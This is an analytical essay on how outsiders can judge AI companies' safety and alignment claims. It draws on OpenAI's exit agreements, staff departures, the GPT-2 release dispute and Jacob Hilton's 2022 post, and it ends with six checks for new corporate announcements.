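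The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies worry about the speed of AI development, but poor evidence that any company will slow down, because few signatories could order that. Dario Amodei's name was missing at first but appeared later the same day. His signature counts for more than several hundred others because he runs Anthropic, but the letter he signed asks a government to act and doesn't commit his own company to anything.

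Statements about an organisation's staff can also become outdated when people leave. In August 2022 Hilton wrote that OpenAI had a governance team, part of its policy research, which advised the company's leaders on avoiding existential risk. By March 2025 Miles Brundage, who had headed policy research, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, had both left. In the discussion under his essay *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, wrote that he left mainly because Brundage's team had dissolved. He could have stayed, but with much less freedom in his research. Hilton's description was probably accurate in 2022, but it was a bad guide to who would be advising OpenAI's leaders in 2025.

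### What "alignment" covers, and whether the plan works

A company can do exactly the alignment work it announced and still disappoint people who understood the announcement differently. Anthropic's first paper, *A general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment*, was about training a chatbot to be helpful, honest and harmless. As Ngo points out, the main examples of harmful behaviour in Anthropic's follow-up paper were gender bias, calling mentally ill people "crazy" and giving opinions on gay marriage. A reader who feared extinction might have assumed that "harmless" referred to that risk. "Helpful" mostly meant doing what users asked, which also makes a better product.

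Ngo regards the "harmless" part as ideological control. That is needlessly harsh, since a company may just want to avoid embarrassing headlines. He also recalls that most alignment staff at OpenAI saw everyday safeguards as a step towards safeguards against catastrophe, so the different meanings are related. Still, an obedient, polite chatbot is very little evidence about whether people could control a system much smarter than themselves. It helps to ask which failure a piece of alignment work is meant to prevent.

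People who agree on what alignment means and care about it may still have a bad plan. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found the people he met at OpenAI "smart and earnest and dead serious", though he admitted he had mostly met those who worked on safety. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he thought it fair to ask whether good intentions can survive bad incentives.

A well-intentioned plan can also rest on a weak argument. OpenAI's August 2022 research plan depended on AI systems eventually doing alignment research. In a passage quoted by the blogger dmm (2022), the company admitted that even the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous if they were not properly aligned. In that case, OpenAI would have to solve much of the alignment problem before it could use AI systems to help solve it. A critic complained that OpenAI had written "we believe" four times in the plan without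 giving readers a reason to believe it.

Another critic compared OpenAI's precautions to those of a school that plans to have its pupils jump off a skyscraper. When a pupil raises the danger, an administrator answers that everyone will wear a hard hat. The pupil might then worry more, because the school has thought about the danger and decided that hard hats are enough. The comparison assumes that the plan is hopeless, which nobody had shown. But although OpenAI's openness about the gap in its plan was evidence of honesty, it did not close the gap.

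### What former staff could not say

It was a mistake to treat a lack of complaints from former OpenAI employees as a good sign, as outsiders often do. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed that the company's exit agreement banned departing employees from criticising it for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to Futurism's summary of her findings. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars.

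Hilton had signed when he left in 2023. According to Fortune, he said he did so only to avoid losing his shares. Kokotajlo gave up his shares so that he would be free to speak.

Altman said that OpenAI had never used this provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as writing of it, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Piper then found his signature on documents that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely. If so, he did not know how the company was keeping its former staff quiet, which is a reason for less confidence in his other statements about how it was run.

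The threat could work without OpenAI ever carrying it out. If six departing employees are all unhappy and each independently has an even chance of speaking out, the chance that all six stay silent is 1 in 64, so silence would be strong evidence that they were not all unhappy. If the risk to their shares cuts each person's chance of speaking out to 5%, the chance that all six stay silent rises to 74%, and outsiders can learn almost nothing from their silence.

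After Piper's reports, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released them from the ban on disparaging the company, except where the ban was mutual. Few said publicly that they had been released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) therefore invited former staff to announce that they were free, so that outsiders would know who might still be bound. Its list of people who had not yet done so included at least 12 working on AI policy and six on safety evaluations. Piper was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone and that most people had not bothered to announce it. She was probably right, but outsiders needed a reporter with inside sources to learn this.

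The agreements also made it harder to interpret what people did say. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees published a letter warning about OpenAI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accompanying charges thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The letter's authors explained that their agreements prevented them from saying more. That may well have been true, but a person with nothing more to say could have offered the same explanation. (The later account of Microsoft testing GPT-4 in India without the joint safety committee's approval makes Kokotajlo's complaint look better founded.)

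### GPT-2, six years later

A company's record is useful only if outsiders remember it correctly, and companies sometimes describe their past in a way that suits their present policy. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI described progress towards AGI as gradual and attributed its caution over GPT-2 in 2019 to an older belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. It argued that people who expect a leap have to practise for it by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need.

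Brundage, who had been closely involved in deciding how to release GPT-2, accused OpenAI of rewriting history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports his argument that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which was exactly what the company now called iterative deployment. He said that "none of it" had depended on expecting a sudden leap.

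The sequence of events supports Brundage's account. OpenAI first gave a few news outlets access to a demonstration, then released a partial version, and released the full model months later. This was a gradual release, whatever anyone at the company believed about AGI. His account is weaker evidence about motives, because he could not know everyone's reasons and was defending a decision he had helped to make. Critics in 2019 also called the caution exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt, so OpenAI did not invent the view that it had been too careful.

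The dispute matters because OpenAI may answer the next request to delay a model by saying it was too cautious once before. Brundage feared that staff would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to stop a release. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be preparing justifications for conduct that might not meet its earlier standards.

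The nonprofit MIRI, which thinks that building superhuman AI with current methods would probably cause human extinction, found a similar problem elsewhere in the document. OpenAI cited its June 2022 research on AI-written criticism as an example of a safety method that improves as models do. But MIRI points out in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that a year after that research, the company announced that its existing techniques would not be enough. A reader can guard against this by checking the original announcement instead of relying on the company's later summary.

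### Safety staff as a recommendation

A company that employs respected safety researchers gains some of their reputation, whether or not they approve of what it does. People argued about this in 2024, when a critic asked 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, to remove OpenAI from its job board. The critic cited the exit agreements, the computing power that the Superalignment team never received, Helen Toner's account of Altman misleading the board, and warnings from former staff. The critic thought it wrong to use a public list to steer people towards jobs that required them to keep their own judgement under pressure, but did not object to everyone who worked at OpenAI.

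Conor Barnes, who managed the job board, replied that a listing was not an endorsement of the employer. The board existed to help people find jobs where they could work on important problems or gain useful skills. After the news about the exit agreements, it had restricted its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. It also linked to an article on the arguments for and against working at an AI company.

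The critic then asked how 80,000 Hours could distinguish an alignment job from a capabilities job with "alignment" in the title, and guessed that there was a 60% chance one of the listed jobs was a capabilities job. Barnes relied on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, which he did not expect to be straightforward lies. That is a reasonable expectation, but OpenAI could honestly use "alignment" to describe work that mainly improves the product.

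Another commenter doubted that the listings did any good, arguing that anyone capable of valuable safety work at OpenAI must already have heard of the company, so a listing mainly made the job look approved. This is slightly overstated, because people who know a company may not know about a particular vacancy. But many readers would take a listing as approval whatever the disclaimer said, and 80,000 Hours later reworded it to reduce that impression.

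Trust in a company's commitment to alignment can be circular. An applicant trusts the job board, the people who run the board trust the company's description of the team, and the public trusts the company because people like the applicant work there. All of this can happen without anyone checking whether the team can delay a launch.

In his essay, which appeared around the end of August 2026, Ngo argues more broadly that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that this made the distinction between alignment and capabilities research mostly meaningless. For example, he recalls that Schulman presented WebGPT at OpenAI as alignment work because a model that could look things up would be more honest. That persuaded several safety-motivated researchers to join the project. Someone on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo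 as "WebGPT minus the Web".

Ngo's clearest example of someone wrongly assumed to endorse OpenAI's strategy is Paul Christiano. Christiano had made good predictions about how AI would develop, and people took his success and thoughtfulness as evidence for the strategy. But Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo understood that he had opposed that strategy inside the company. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there, so outsiders counted him as a supporter of a policy he had argued against in private.

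Ngo faults himself too. He once downvoted a post that criticised the alignment community's closeness to AI companies, and thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. He also says most alignment researchers there did no better than Christiano.

Much of the essay is about self-deception, which is hard to prove. Ngo openly gives people's stated motives less weight than is usual on the forums where he writes, and he is judging years-old decisions in hindsight. The argument about endorsement does not depend on any of this. Even if Christiano was right to work at OpenAI, outsiders would have been wrong to infer that he agreed with its strategy. A safety researcher's presence at a company shows at most that they think they can do more good there than elsewhere, and someone who thinks the company is reckless may have the strongest reason to believe they can.

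A researcher from an alignment group in Prague raised a practical objection. In early 2023 the group saw ways to make language models more capable and chose not to publish them, but nobody gives credit for unwritten papers. The group had trouble keeping staff and raising money, while people listened to Kokotajlo's warnings partly because he had worked at OpenAI. If everyone with high standards stayed away from AI companies, fewer insiders would be able to report what was happening there. This is a good reason for some safety-motivated people to join, but outsiders still shouldn't treat their joining as a recommendation.

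### Hilton's post before the launch

Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* is a good test of how much an outsider could have learned from a public statement, because he posted it three months before ChatGPT's release. Altman and Mira Murati reviewed a draft. The table sorts the post's main claims into checkable facts, reports of what leaders believed, and predictions, but omits the staff numbers, which have proved reasonably accurate.

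| Claim in August 2022 | Type | What an outsider could fairly conclude then | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonprofit board has the highest authority, and its mission comes before profit | Fact | True on paper, but the board might not use its power | Weakened: outside directors learned of ChatGPT after its release, and Altman was back five days after the board fired him |
| Most interpretability research stopped after Anthropic's founders left | Fact | Very likely true, since it made OpenAI look worse | Supported: OpenAI admitted to underinvesting in interpretability |
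| Ilya Sutskever has begun spending half his time on safety | Fact | Plausible, but only insiders could check | Supported for a time: he co-led Superalignment from 2023, then left in 2024 |
| Leaders care about reducing existential risk | Belief | They knew the arguments; nobody could say what they would give up | Weakened: Hilton himself became less sure |
| OpenAI releases models to earn money and also to learn about safety | Belief | Plausible, with no way to tell which aim would win | Mixed: OpenAI learned from ChatGPT, but already knew about many of its problems |
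| Leaders would change their minds about strategy given clear enough evidence | Prediction | Untestable, because Hilton did not say what evidence would be enough | Still hard to test |
| Leaders would welcome talented researchers with new alignment projects | Prediction | Worth waiting to see | Mixed: OpenAI launched Superalignment, then gave it much less computing power than the team expected |

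An outsider could fairly have concluded that OpenAI did real alignment research and that its leaders had heard the main arguments about extinction. Its leaders also let an employee disagree with them in public, at least mildly. Hilton wrote that OpenAI should be focusing more on alignment and that most of its staff had not joined because of existential risk, which a person writing pure publicity would have left out. He also made clear which meaning of alignment he had in mind by distinguishing "practical" alignment, for products already in use, from "scalable" alignment, for systems that people could no longer supervise.

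The outsider could not have concluded that OpenAI would delay a product for safety, because Hilton made no such promise and had no power to keep one. Altman and Murati reviewed his draft and could have corrected any mistakes, which makes his facts more reliable. But the review also makes his opinions about the leaders less reliable, because an employee who thought his chief executive did not care about extinction would be unlikely to say so in a draft the chief executive was going to read.

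The most useful warning about ChatGPT was Hilton's account of the GPT-3 release. He wrote that GPT-3 and the API had drawn attention to large language models and created "somewhat of a competitive spirit". He didn't think OpenAI had predicted this, though he thought it could have. A commenter asked whether the company had learned any general lesson, and worried that it saw no reason to hold back when it couldn't predict exactly what would go wrong. OpenAI then released ChatGPT without foreseeing the much bigger race that followed. Readers would have been better prepared for that race if they had paid more attention to what happened after GPT-3 than to what OpenAI's leaders were said to believe.

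Hilton's defenders can point out that his individual facts were accurate, and that some were useful to people deciding whether to work at OpenAI or with it. His critics mostly accepted this but objected that he had refuted claims hardly anyone made. One wrote that almost nobody thought OpenAI did no work on scalable alignment, was purely a profit-making company, or was unaware of the danger of a race. The serious complaint about races was that OpenAI knew the danger and made it worse anyway, and the charter's promise to help a rival at the last moment did not address that complaint.

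Another commenter wrote a parody in which the narrator speaks up for a friend at the tobacco company Philip Morris, correcting misconceptions about the company with a list of similarly accurate facts. The critic who had called the misconceptions Hilton listed rare thought the comparison overstated, because Philip Morris was probably being more deliberately deceptive than Hilton. But the critic felt that, whatever Hilton intended, his post worked much like "safetywashing", publicity that makes a company look safer than it is. Hilton said he had met people who held the misconceptions, and there is no reason to doubt it. But the critics were right about the effect, because a reader could come away thinking that he had answered the main objections to OpenAI when he had mostly answered easier ones.

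Hilton's opinion of his post fell over time. In December 2023 he called it somewhat obsolete and regretted bringing up the split with Anthropic, but still thought it had conveyed some useful information. In May 2024 he stood by the individual facts but was less sure what OpenAI's leaders had believed or cared about. He also thought he might have overstated how good a place OpenAI was to work on existential risk, and said the post's overall message now seemed off. In March 2026 he added a warning that many of the post's claims were no longer true, and that OpenAI and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements designed to obscure the truth".

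When Hilton wrote the mild review of December 2023, he was still under an agreement not to criticise OpenAI or disclose the agreement itself. The agreement may not have changed what he wrote, but readers who took the review as a former employee's free judgement had no way of knowing that he could lose his shares for writing a harsher one.

### Six checks for a new announcement

The checks below are in order of how quickly a reader can usually make them.

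1. **Whom does it bind?** Look for a person or body with the power to stop a release or move money.
2. **To what?** Look for an action that an outsider could recognise. "Take safety seriously" is not one.
3. **By when?** Without a date, a company can always say that it is still working on it.
4. **At what cost?** Work out what the company would lose by keeping its word, and whether it would have done the same thing anyway.
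5. **Who checks?** Find out whether the checker can choose what to examine and publish the results.
6. **What happened last time?** Compare the company's earlier promises, in their original wording, with what it did.

Hilton's post fails the first check, so it had no value as a promise. It was still useful as testimony, and the value of testimony depends on what the witness could have known and whether he was free to say it.

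If a company's conduct conflicts with its announcements, the conduct should usually count for more. Budgets are the best place to start. An independently confirmed figure for the computing power that alignment researchers had used over the past year would outweigh any number of general statements. Spending plans can also show that a company does not act on its own arguments. Ngo remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that it was safer to develop AGI quickly, before the world had built up a large stock of chips that could make a new system suddenly much more powerful. Ngo later heard that Altman wanted to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may have changed his mind instead, but in either case outsiders could learn more about his strategy from the factory plans than from his argument.

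Delaying a release is good evidence of a commitment to safety if the company expected to lose sales and could have cancelled the launch because of what it found during the delay. A delay spent waiting for servers shows nothing about that commitment.

Lobbying deserves more weight than public support for regulation, because lobbyists deal with the wording of actual laws. According to one critical history of OpenAI's lobbying, the company called for regulation in general while working against binding rules, including the European Union's AI Act in 2022. If that is right, those calls should count for very little.

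Departures are strong evidence when several well-placed people leave separately, give the same reason and lose something by saying so, as Kokotajlo did. A lack of departures is much harder to interpret. Ngo notes that no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over the company's decision to build some of the most advanced models, and suspects that the staff got used to the change gradually. They may also have agreed with it. Before drawing any conclusion from their silence, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic asks departing staff to sign.
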